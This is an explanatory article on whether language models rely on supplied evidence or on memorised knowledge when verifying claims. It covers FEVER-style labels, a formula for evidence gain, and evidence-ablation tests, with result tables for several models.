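# Whether language models use the evidence they are given when checking claims, and how fine-tuning changes this

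## Checking a claim against a text and checking it from memory

Claim verification means assigning a verdict to a claim, normally by comparing the claim with a text. It is the last step of automated fact-checking, after a program has found documents that bear on the claim and picked out the relevant sentences. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict text, now do much of this step. A developer puts the claim and a document into the prompt, which is the text the model receives as input, and the model returns a verdict.

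Such a model can base its verdict on the document or on what it learned about the subject in training. The two usually agree, and when they do, a correct verdict doesn't show which one the model used.

Take the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", an illustration that comes from Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Suppose that the document beside it has three sentences:

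1. Queen are a rock band from Britain; Freddie Mercury, Brian May and Roger Taylor started the group in London in 1970.
2. John Deacon joined them later as bass player.
3. Their early records drew on progressive rock and heavy metal.

Sentence 1 settles the claim. Sentences 2 and 3 are about the same band but not about where it started, so a person who had only those two and had never heard of Queen couldn't judge the claim. A language model's training text almost certainly contained many pages about Queen, so the model might return the right verdict with all three sentences, with only the last two, or with no document at all.

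### FEVER and its three verdicts

The usual verdicts are SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION (NEI). They come from FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues presented in *FEVER* (2018). Annotators took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short claims from them. They then altered the claims by rephrasing them, negating them, swapping one thing for another, or making them more specific or more general. Replacing London with Leeds in the Queen claim would be a swap of this kind.

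In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence gave each claim a verdict. When they chose SUPPORTS or REFUTES, they also marked the sentences that justified the verdict, which are called the gold evidence. In the Queen document, the gold evidence is sentence 1.

Gold evidence is enough to settle a claim, but other sentences may settle it too. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence usable as evidence on a sample of claims. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of what the experts found. Deleting the gold evidence from a document may therefore leave another sentence that settles the claim.

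Annotators had to base their verdict only on the selected sentences. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", the guidelines favoured NEI when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not rule out a Canadian one. Even an annotator who was quite sure that Shakira is not Canadian had to set that knowledge aside.

Nobody can leave out all outside knowledge, because reading any text takes some knowledge of words and of how the world works. The same guidelines told annotators to apply common sense, so a sentence that puts the series finale of Friends in 2004 counts as refuting the claim "David Schwimmer finished acting in Friends in 2005." The knowledge at issue in claim verification is only knowledge of the fact that the text is there to establish.

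### Does the text support the claim, and is the claim true?

Thorne and colleagues chose not to use TRUE and FALSE as verdicts in FEVER because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. Their annotators answered the question "Does this text support the claim?" (the support question) rather than "Is the claim true?" (the truth question). The two questions have the same answer when the text is accurate and complete, which is probably why people so often treat them as one.

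A misprint in the text can give the two questions different answers. Suppose sentence 1 gives the year as 1979 instead of 1970. The text then refutes the claim "Queen formed in 1970", although the claim is true, and supports "Queen formed in 1979", which is false. A model that answers REFUTES to the first claim is correct if the developer wanted to check the claim against the text, but wrong if the developer wanted to know whether it is true.

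In a real example from FEVER, two Wikipedia pages ranked Pakistan's economy differently, one as the 41st largest in the world and the other as the 42nd. A claim that it ranks 41st would be labelled SUPPORTS if checked against the first page and REFUTES if checked against the second, even though the actual size of the economy is the same in both cases.

Prompts often fail to separate the two questions. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used three prompts for *AfrIFact*, a dataset of more than 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English. All three restrict the model to the material provided, but one also defines "Support" as a case where "the claim is accurate". This does no harm when the document is accurate, but with the misprinted Queen document, no verdict would satisfy both halves of the instruction.

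Scoring can introduce the same ambiguity. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, altered evidence to point to the wrong verdict, gave it to models, and counted an answer as right when it matched the truth. Under the rule that FEVER's annotators followed, that answer would be an error. Either standard is defensible, but they measure different skills, so their scores are not directly comparable. Deng and colleagues use a separate prompt for each task. In one, they tell the model to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence"; in the other, they supply no document and tell it to use general knowledge.

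### What a model can judge unaided

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of its training text. Linking the band Queen with London makes text about the band easier to predict, so the link ends up in the weights along with grammar and spelling. Researchers call what a model holds in this way its parametric knowledge, or memory for short. The model cannot look back at the text it learned from, and its memory contains nothing about events later than that text.

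Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, propose a task that relies on this memory alone. A verifier receives a claim without any evidence, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and must return the probability that it is true. It can use only signals inside the model, such as its output probabilities or the activity of its internal layers. They state that the target is factual correctness, not faithfulness to a retrieved text.

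Many claims in the standard datasets can be checked from memory. FEVER's claims come from popular Wikipedia pages, and one about a famous band or a capital city repeats something that probably appeared many times in the training text. But a model's memory doesn't cover every claim. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 to check claims directly. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the rest.

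If there is no text, the correct answer to the support question is NEI for every claim, including the one about Queen. A test without a document therefore only makes sense as a test of the truth question, where answering NEI amounts to abstaining.

A system that judges claims correctly without a document may also be relying on patterns in their wording rather than on memory. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) describes a problem that Schuster and colleagues found in FEVER in 2019. Claims containing a negation were so often false that a system that saw only the claim could do as well as one that also saw the evidence. Such a system needs no knowledge of the subject because it has learned how annotators write false claims.

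A single model may also be good at recalling facts but struggle to answer from a given text, or the other way around. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore scores the two skills on separate tests, one for answers grounded in a given document and one for factual questions answered from memory.

### Four ways to put the claim to the model

Experiments on claim verification differ in what the prompt contains, and their labels for it are not consistent. Four arrangements cover most of them.

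| Condition | Text beside the Queen claim | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | None | Vazhentsev and colleagues |
| Claim with document | Sentences 1 to 3 | Deng and colleagues; Azime and colleagues, as "without evidence" |
| Claim with evidence sentences alone | Sentence 1 | Thorne and colleagues, as "gold sentences" |
| Claim with document plus marked evidence | Sentences 1 to 3, then sentence 1 again under its own heading | Azime and colleagues, as "with evidence" |

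The phrase "without evidence" can mislead because studies use it for different conditions. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026), the model sees only the claim in the condition without evidence, and the claim plus its gold evidence sentences in the other. The difference in accuracy measures what the model gains from having the text. Azime and colleagues keep the whole document in the prompt in both conditions and vary only whether the relevant sentences also appear separately, so the difference measures what the model gains from having those sentences pointed out. That difference could be small even if the model relied on the relevant sentences both times, because it may have found them in the document by itself.

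Evidence gain is accuracy with evidence minus accuracy in some comparison condition, so the figure is incomplete unless that condition is specified.

Accuracy also depends on whether a model receives the evidence alone or inside a document it has to search. Thorne and colleagues tested a small neural network, much weaker than a present-day language model, both ways. It chose the right verdict for 80.82% of claims when it received the gold evidence sentences and for 63.68% when it received the full text around them. (Claims labelled "not enough info" (NEI) have no gold evidence, so sentences from a related page stood in for it.) Current models search far better, but one that gives a wrong verdict when working from a full document may have missed the evidence rather than ignored it.

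### What it means to use the evidence

A model can return the right verdict and cite the right sentence without having used that sentence to reach the verdict. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document stating that it is Berlin. The model may produce "Berlin" from memory, then look for a passage that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but the model added it to justify an answer it had already reached.

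In that case, there is no causal link between the evidence and the verdict. A model uses the evidence when its verdict would have changed had the evidence been different. Let V(c, E) be the verdict on claim c with evidence E in the prompt. The model uses E if V(c, E′) differs from V(c, E) for some changed evidence E′ that warrants a different verdict. This last condition is needed because a verdict that flips when someone moves a comma shows only that the model is unstable. Over a large set of claims, evidence dependence is the degree to which verdicts change when the evidence is removed or altered.

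A single answer to a single prompt can never establish this, because the definition compares two situations. An experimenter has to intervene, and there are three ways to do it:

- *Adding evidence.* The model first judges the claim alone, then judges it again with an accurate text, and the experimenter looks at whether wrong verdicts become right.
- *Removing evidence.* The experimenter deletes the sentences that justify the verdict and asks again, as Deng and colleagues do, to see whether the model withdraws to NEI.
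- *Altering evidence.* The experimenter rewrites the text so that it points to the opposite verdict and checks which way the model goes.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) turns the third method into an exact procedure for question answering. The experimenter finds a value that occurs in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including titles, and has the model answer again. The model used the passages if it now gives the false value, and relied on memory if it gives the original. Answers that contain both values or neither count as undetermined. The experimenter excludes cases where the value occurs in the question from the start, because the question must stay the same.

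These interventions can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model still answers SUPPORTS after sentence 1 is removed, but switches to REFUTES when sentence 1 is changed to say that the band comes from Stockholm. The model follows the text when it addresses the claim and otherwise relies on memory. It therefore uses the evidence according to the alteration test but not according to the removal test. Averaging the two results into one score would be a mistake, because they describe different behaviors and a developer may want one without the other.

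### When each source lets the checker down

Whether a model draws on the text or on memory hardly matters in practice for the Queen claim, but it matters a good deal when memory is likely to be missing or wrong, most clearly with new facts. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events of 2024 and 2025, which were later than the tested models' training data, and kept only claims that the models got wrong unaided. A model can get the answer to such claims only from the text.

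Local facts are a less obvious case, because they can be old and well documented but still rare in the training text. *AfrIFact* includes claims about regional leaders, food, currencies and history, drawn from Wikipedia articles and news in the languages concerned. A model that has seen little of this material may still give a confident verdict. Disputed facts are a problem because memory comes without a source. If two references rank Pakistan's economy differently, the reader can't tell which one a verdict from memory follows and has nothing to check. A verdict that depends on a particular document shares that document's faults, but the reader can trace them to the document.

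Search can return pages that are outdated, mistaken or deliberately false, and a model that follows them uncritically will repeat their errors in its verdict. A correct memory is then useful if the developer wants to know whether the claim is true. In their tests, Sun and colleagues count a model as successful if it keeps a correct verdict after they have falsified the evidence, but they give it no credit for keeping its verdict when the claim concerns an event later than its training data.

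## Why accuracy with and without evidence can come out nearly equal

The simplest way to test whether a model uses evidence is to compare its accuracy with and without it. Adding evidence often raises accuracy by only a few points. This small gain doesn't show that the model made little use of the evidence, because a model can change its verdict on hundreds of claims and still end up with the same accuracy.

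### Corrected verdicts and spoiled verdicts

Let A be the model's accuracy when it sees only the claims. Adding evidence can correct some of its wrong verdicts and spoil some of its right ones. Let C be the share of wrong verdicts that become right (the correction rate) and K the share of right verdicts that stay right. Accuracy with evidence is AK + (1 − A)C, and subtracting A gives the evidence gain:

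G = (1 − A)C − A(1 − K)

(1 − A)C is the share of all claims that the model gets wrong without the evidence but right with it, and A(1 − K) is the share that it gets right without the evidence but wrong with it.

A model with A = 0.8 gets 800 of 1,000 claims right from the claims alone. If it ignores the evidence, its verdicts stay the same, so K = 1, C = 0 and the gain is zero. A second model with the same claim-only accuracy might use the evidence to correct 120 of its 200 errors, but also change 120 of its 800 right verdicts to wrong ones. Then C = 0.6, K = 0.85 and the gain is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0. Both models score 80% with and without evidence, although the evidence changed 240 of the second model's verdicts and none of the first's.

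The gain is positive only if C is more than A/(1 − A) times as large as 1 − K. That ratio is 1 when A = 0.5, 4 when A = 0.8, and 9 when A = 0.9. Evidence therefore helps a model that already knows most of the answers only if the model makes very few mistakes in reading it. The gain also can't exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that were wrong without evidence.

A model that judges a claim correctly without evidence can get it wrong when given accurate evidence. It may misread the evidence, or answer "not enough information" (NEI) because the evidence omits something the model knew. Some correct verdicts without evidence are also lucky guesses, which the model may not repeat on a second attempt.

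*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which such changes cancelled out almost exactly. Llama 3.1 70B judged expert-written biomedical claims from the SciFact dataset, first alone and then with research abstracts found by keyword search. Accuracy went from 47.0% to 47.3%, but the F1 scores for individual labels changed much more. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's verdicts with a given label that are right) and recall (the share of the claims with that label that the model finds). It fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for SUPPORTS and rose from 0.13 to 0.53 for NEI (not enough information), so the abstracts must have changed many verdicts.

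### Five models on three datasets

Bernardelle and colleagues measured the gain for five models whose weights are public: two from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models had to answer SUPPORTS or REFUTES, and the claims came from three datasets:

- FEVEROUS, by Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, has claims that annotators checked against sentences and table cells in Wikipedia.
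- HOVER, by Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, has claims that combine facts from two to four Wikipedia articles.
- ClimateFEVER, by Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020), in *CLIMATE-FEVER*, has real claims about climate change from the internet, with sentences from Wikipedia as evidence.

Each cell gives accuracy on the claim alone, then accuracy with gold evidence.

| Model | HOVER | FEVEROUS | ClimateFEVER |
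|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

On FEVEROUS, the evidence helped every model a great deal. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.82, so it corrected at least half of its errors (0.18 out of 0.36), and more than half if any of its correct answers became wrong. The content of the claims probably explains this. A FEVEROUS claim is more than twice as long as a FEVER claim and rests on an average of 1.4 sentences and 3.3 table cells. Few models will have memorized a figure from the middle of a Wikipedia table, but a model can easily use the figure once it is in the prompt.

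The same model gained only one point on HOVER, from 0.64 to 0.65, although it had just as many errors to correct. Llama-3.1-70B also gained one point on ClimateFEVER, from 0.83 to 0.84. These two small gains probably have different causes.

### Little room on ClimateFEVER

Llama-3.1-70B correctly judged 83% of the ClimateFEVER claims without evidence, so adding evidence could raise its accuracy by at most 17 points. Public debate about the climate repeats the same claims and rebuttals, and a large model has had many chances to learn them. Across the five models, the gain from evidence shrinks steadily as claim-only accuracy rises, from eight points for Llama-3.1-8B to one point for Llama-3.1-70B.

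The real limit is probably lower than 100%, because some of the labels are doubtful. Evidence can't correct an error that exists only because the label is wrong. Diggelmann and colleagues had annotators decide whether each evidence sentence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. The annotators' agreement was 0.334, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Usmanova and colleagues had two of Anthropic's Claude models review 40 errors from four datasets, including ClimateFEVER, and both models classified 38% of the errors as the result of mistaken or debatable labels. The researchers treat differences of less than about five points on these datasets as noise.

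This makes a ceiling plausible but doesn't prove where it is. The agreement figure includes decisions about NEI, which are the hardest. Bernardelle and colleagues left out the NEI claims, so agreement on the remaining claims is probably higher.

### Plenty of room on HOVER

On HOVER, by contrast, an accuracy of 0.65 is well below what the evidence makes possible. People given the gold evidence correctly judged 90% of a sample of 100 claims. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 81.2% after Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on HOVER's own examples.

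Accuracy with and without evidence can come out nearly equal most likely because the models fail to combine the facts in the evidence. One HOVER claim states that the Ford Fusion was introduced for model year 2006 and that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season drives it in a NASCAR series. One article gives the car's model year, another names the rookie as Patrick Carpentier, and a third connects Carpentier with the car. A model that reads each sentence correctly still gets the claim wrong if it doesn't combine these facts.

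A rival explanation is that HOVER's negative label covers both refuted claims and claims with too little evidence. The dataset has only two labels, SUPPORTED and NOT-SUPPORTED. Jiang and colleagues merged the two negative categories because a new annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time with three labels, but 90% with two. They give the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie by an American director, with evidence that an English director made a particular film that year. The evidence doesn't settle the claim, because Bale could have starred in another film as well.

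Bernardelle and colleagues relabelled NOT-SUPPORTED as REFUTES. The evidence doesn't refute the Bale claim, so neither label fits, but a model that answers SUPPORTS is marked wrong. BERT had learned from thousands of examples what the negative label covers, which may account for part of its lead. FEVEROUS defines refutation differently again. It counts "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence calling her Colombian, whereas FEVER's guidelines favoured NEI.

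Two results would help decide between the explanations. If the models fail to link facts, their accuracy with evidence should be lower for claims that need more articles. If the label causes the errors, they should occur mostly on NOT-SUPPORTED claims and become rarer when the prompt offers "not supported" as an answer. Bernardelle and colleagues do not break down accuracy with evidence by number of articles or by label.

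It is also unclear how evenly the labels were split. HOVER's development set, which they used, contains 2,000 claims with each label, so always giving the same answer would score 0.50. But the share of claims with each label can be calculated from the recall for both labels and the precision for one, and for four of the five models the reported figures fit a split of about 41 to 59. Only the figures for Llama-3.1-70B fit an even split. If 59% of the claims did carry one label, always giving that label would score 0.59, and Qwen3-32B's claim-only accuracy would be only five points higher.

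### Claims whose wording gives the verdict away

The more accurately a model can judge claims without evidence, the less the evidence can add. Giveaway wording, such as the negations in FEVER's false claims, raises this claim-only accuracy. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to predict FEVER's verdicts from the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict, and came within about eight points of a leading system that also read the evidence.

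Annotators' wording habits explain much of this. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to" were in claims with the verdict REFUTES. BERT had also learned from Wikipedia before this training, so it might have known some of the facts. To separate the effect of wording from that of prior knowledge, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Random representations carry no knowledge of the world, yet accuracy dropped only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of what the classifier used must have been in the wording.

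To fix this, they built a test set in which a claim's wording gives no clue to whether it is true. They took a pair such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is English, then wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence say he is American. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs. Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a system that reads only the claim can do no better than guess. BERT, trained this time on claims together with their evidence, scored 86.2% on FEVER's own SUPPORTS and REFUTES pairs but 58.3% on the new ones.

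The measured gain from evidence also depends on which labels the test includes. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on FEVER with and without the evidence. With all three labels, it scored 61.5% on the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence, a gain of 27 points. Without the NEI claims, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%, a gain of 13 points, or about half as much. Gains from two-label tests like those of Bernardelle and colleagues are therefore not comparable with gains from three-label tests.

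Fine-tuning a model on a dataset lets it learn the annotators' habits, which a model that is only prompted has had less opportunity to do. One way to check for such habits is to train a simple classifier on the claims alone and see how much more accurate it is than always giving the same answer. On HOVER, BERT reached 63.7% this way, even though Jiang and colleagues had limited the number of negated claims and made sure that 60% of those they kept contained no explicit negation word.

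### One verdict for nearly everything

A model that gives the same answer to every claim, with or without evidence, has a gain of zero, and its accuracy is the share of claims with that label, which can be high. ClimateFEVER has 655 claims labelled SUPPORTS and 253 labelled REFUTES, so always answering SUPPORTS would score 72%. Llama-3.1-8B also scored 72% from the claims alone. In AVeriTeC, another dataset of real-world claims, the most common verdict is "refuted". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found that always giving this verdict would be right for 66% of its sample, while its complete fact-checking system, with evidence, was right for 65.0%.

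Measuring recall separately for each label shows whether a model is just giving the same answer every time. A model that does so correctly labels every claim of one kind and none of the other, so its average recall is 50%. Llama-3.1-8B correctly labeled 86% of the ClimateFEVER claims with one label and 67% of those with the other, an average of about 77%. It was therefore distinguishing true claims from false ones, and its accuracy matched that of a constant answer by coincidence.

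Models more often lean strongly towards one verdict than give the same verdict every time. The precision and recall that Bernardelle and colleagues report imply that, without evidence, Llama-3.1-70B gave the same verdict to about four in five claims from HOVER and from FEVEROUS. Their column headings identify that verdict as REFUTES, but it is uncertain which verdict the model favoured, because the headings for ClimateFEVER appear to be swapped. They wrongly imply that REFUTES is the more common label in that dataset. Either way, a good part of the model's claim-only accuracy on HOVER and FEVEROUS came from a default answer, and some of the "right verdicts" in the formula were right by luck.

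A default answer can also inflate the gain from evidence. Usmanova and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on ClimateFEVER with four possible verdicts instead of two. It answered REFUTES in over 85% of cases, and its claim-only accuracy was 24%, no better than random guessing. Retrieved evidence added 20 points, but much of that gain may reflect the low starting point. In the two-label test, the same model had scored 83% on claims from the same dataset, so claim-only accuracy depends on the prompt and the labels as well as on what a model remembers.

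### Evidence that never reaches the verdict

If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, even a model that relies on it completely will gain little. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) shows this with 1,752 biomedical and health claims. Deka and Singh scored language models that returned only a label by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels. The score was 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, and 0.648 with gold evidence. The small gain from the retrieved abstracts, about 4% of the gain from gold evidence, is therefore not enough to show that the models ignored them. When a claim's original source was a known PubMed abstract, the search placed it among the top ten results only 22% of the time.

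Stronger models have the same problem. Usmanova and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the five in the table above, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC with the same prompt throughout. It was right about 51 claims with no evidence, 24 with retrieved evidence and 55 with gold evidence. They conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. Part of the fall from 51 to 24 may reflect careful reading, because if the retrieved documents didn't settle a claim, NEI was the correct answer to the support question, but the scoring counted it as an error. Gold evidence raised the total by only four claims, too few to show how much this model depends on a text.

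To test whether poor evidence is the reason, researchers can replace it with gold evidence and keep everything else fixed. When Usmanova and colleagues did this with two Llama models on four datasets, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points over the condition with retrieved documents. On SciFact, where retrieved abstracts had barely changed overall accuracy, it rose by 18 points for the larger model and 19 for the smaller.

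A system's final answer can also fail to reflect good evidence that the model has read. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the annotated evidence through a system built around an open 9-billion-parameter model. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite verdict, and in 33 of those cases the complete evidence was in the prompt. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but validation rules in the surrounding software overturned it.

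In one case, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, and the evidence stated that it honours them. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The software found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". To catch such cases, an experimenter has to save the full prompt and the model's raw reply as well as the final verdict.

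The gain will also be small if the comparison prompt already contains the evidence, as in *AfrIFact*, where both prompts include the whole document. Reading both prompts is enough to check for this.

### How far memory alone can go

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested claim checking without a document on nine datasets. Their main score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, averaged 84.0 from memory. This score can't be used as the accuracy A in the formula, because accuracy also depends on where a system draws the line between true and false. But it shows that a model can usually rank a false claim as more doubtful than a true one without being given any text.

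They also tested smaller models with and without the top five snippets from a Google search. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.7 without the snippets and 77.7 with them, another gain that looks negligible, but the effect varied widely across the nine datasets. The snippets added 11.5 points on AVeriTeC and 21.4 on X-Fact, which has claims in 25 languages. On the other seven, they left the score unchanged or lowered it by at most 2.8 points.

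The seven flat results also have more than one cause. On a dataset of statements that a city is in a certain country, the model scored 98.6 from memory, so evidence could add little. On another, built from questions about both famous and obscure subjects, it scored 72.8 with and without the snippets. GPT-4.1 reached 84.7 there from memory, so a higher score was possible. Either the snippets lacked the answer or the model failed to use it. On X-Fact, the models declined to judge up to 58% of non-English claims when they had to answer from memory, so some of the gain there may come from fewer refusals.

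As models memorize more facts, the accuracy they gain from evidence on familiar claims has to shrink, even if they would follow any text they were given. A strong model should therefore gain little on an old dataset, and a small gain there is a poor reason to think that the model uses evidence badly.

### What follows from a small gain

A small gain does show that, for this model, this prompt and claims of this kind, adding this text won't raise accuracy by much. A developer deciding whether to pay for a search step can use that result if the claims in the test resemble the ones the system will check.

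Nearly equal accuracy with and without evidence shows very little about how often the evidence changed a verdict. Let A be the accuracy without evidence and G the gain in accuracy with it. When there are only two labels, every changed verdict either corrects an error or makes a right answer wrong. The share of claims corrected is at least G and at most 1 − A, and the share made wrong is the share corrected minus G. The share of verdicts that changed therefore lies between G and 2(1 − A) − G.

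| Case | Claim-only accuracy | Gain | Fewest verdicts changed | Most verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B on FEVEROUS | 0.64 | 0.18 | 18% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B on HOVER | 0.64 | 0.01 | 1% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B on ClimateFEVER | 0.83 | 0.01 | 1% | 33% |

The large gain on FEVEROUS means the evidence must have changed a fair number of verdicts. On HOVER, the model could have ignored the evidence, changed its verdicts on most of the claims, or done almost anything in between.

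A one-point gain may also be due to chance. If a share f of the verdicts on n claims changes, the standard error of a small gain is roughly √(f/n). For the 907 ClimateFEVER claims, with one verdict in ten changing, the standard error is about one point, as large as the gain. Some verdicts would change even if the prompt stayed the same, since Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical requests can produce different verdicts. Running the claim-only condition twice shows how many such changes to expect.

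Reporting how many verdicts the evidence corrected and how many it spoiled would replace the table's wide ranges with exact figures. Even then, most claims would reveal little about whether the model used the evidence, because the evidence and the model's memory support the same verdict. For Llama-3.1-70B on ClimateFEVER, this applies to nearly every verdict it kept among the 83% that were right without evidence. Experimenters have to remove or change the evidence to find out what those verdicts are based on.

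## Removing the evidence to see whether the verdict changes

Deng and colleagues developed a procedure called Fact-Ablated Evaluation, which removes the evidence to test whether models change their verdict to NEI. They ran it on five language models that had no special training for the task.

### Five questions about one claim

The model receives a claim and a document with numbered sentences, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. A program deletes those sentences and has the model judge the claim again using the remaining text. It repeats this, deleting the newly cited sentences each time, for four rounds in total, so the model judges each claim five times. Deng and colleagues stopped there because accuracy had levelled off and because models with little text left often cited sentences that didn't exist.

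If the model answers SUPPORTS for the Queen claim and cites sentence 1, the next prompt contains only sentences 2 and 3, and the correct verdict becomes NEI. With the real FEVER document, which is longer, Llama 3 8B kept its verdict when sentence 1 was removed and cited sentence 7 instead.

The test uses only claims labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES, and the scoring compares every answer with that original label, even after the deletions. Accuracy should therefore be high at the start and fall to zero once the evidence is gone. Let a₀ be the accuracy with the whole document and aᵣ the accuracy after r rounds of deletion. The retained accuracy is

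gᵣ = aᵣ / a₀

and three scores follow from these figures, with R = 4 as the last round:

- Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − g₁
- End-State Retention = 1 − g_R
- Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R) / R

Higher is better on all three, although two of the names suggest the opposite. "End-State Retention" is the share of its initial accuracy that the model has lost by the end, so "end-state score" is a clearer name.

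Llama 3.1 8B judged 83.08% of the FEVER claims correctly with the whole document. Its immediate sensitivity was 43.79 on a scale of 0 to 100, so after the program deleted the sentences it first cited, the model still gave the original label for 83.08 × (1 − 0.4379), or about 46.7%, of the claims. Its end-state score was 67.85, so the figure after four rounds was about 26.7%. Most of the loss came in the first round, and the rest came gradually.

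The ideal offset is harder to interpret than the other two scores because it uses raw accuracy instead of retained accuracy. If two models both keep half of their initial accuracy in every round, one that starts at 80% gets an ideal offset of 60, while one that starts at 50% gets 75. The worse fact-checker therefore appears better grounded in the text.

### Accuracy does not predict sensitivity

Each cell gives the initial accuracy, the immediate sensitivity and the end-state score. Check-COVID, the only dataset here not yet discussed, pairs claims about COVID-19 with evidence from scientific and medical sources.

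| Model | FEVER | SciFact | ClimateFEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 / 54.91 / 78.21 | 83.44 / 62.84 / 99.07 | 65.49 / 75.08 / 96.63 | 88.60 / 66.33 / 97.43 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 / 75.15 / 98.33 | 77.44 / 76.26 / 97.81 | 48.62 / 73.70 / 96.83 | 79.94 / 70.86 / 96.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 / 66.95 / 95.45 | 76.33 / 73.56 / 99.83 | 51.71 / 79.74 / 100 | 83.71 / 68.89 / 99.74 |
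| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.94 / 59.95 / 83.49 | 76.84 / 62.46 / 97.14 | 63.29 / 55.40 / 82.40 | 83.94 / 53.13 / 93.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 / 43.79 / 67.85 | 82.66 / 47.72 / 93.25 | 69.35 / 37.14 / 72.94 | 83.05 / 44.72 / 92.81 |

Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally accurate on FEVER, at 83.19% and 83.08%, but their sensitivities were 66.95 and 43.79. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy on that dataset but the second-lowest sensitivity, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest accuracy and the highest sensitivity.

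Deng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that models without special training rely more on memory than on the evidence. In 16 of the table's 20 cells, the model lost more than half of its accuracy after the first deletion, and the four exceptions are all Llama's. After four rounds, the loss exceeded 90% in 15 cells. The table does show that every model kept some verdicts after the sentences it had cited were deleted, and that the share kept varied widely between models of similar accuracy.

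Differences in how often models abstain may explain part of this variation. The test contains no claims labelled NEI, so abstaining always counts as an error when the model has the whole document and always as an improvement after the evidence is deleted. A model that abstains more often therefore scores lower on accuracy and higher on sensitivity, even if it is no better at using the evidence.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found this pattern in a different removal test. They gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with a packet of passages that mixed the annotated evidence with passages written for other claims on related topics. A second packet of the same size contained only passages from other claims. Qwen 3.5 9B gave a definite verdict on 203 claims with the evidence and 43 without it, while the larger Qwen 3.5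 27B gave one on 146 with the evidence and 21 without it. The larger model was better at withholding a verdict when the evidence was missing, but it also withheld one more often when the evidence was there, and it was right about 156 claims overall against the smaller model's 186. Pavlíček and colleagues describe the models as moving along one scale, from deciding often to deciding rarely, without separating cases that had the evidence from cases that didn't.

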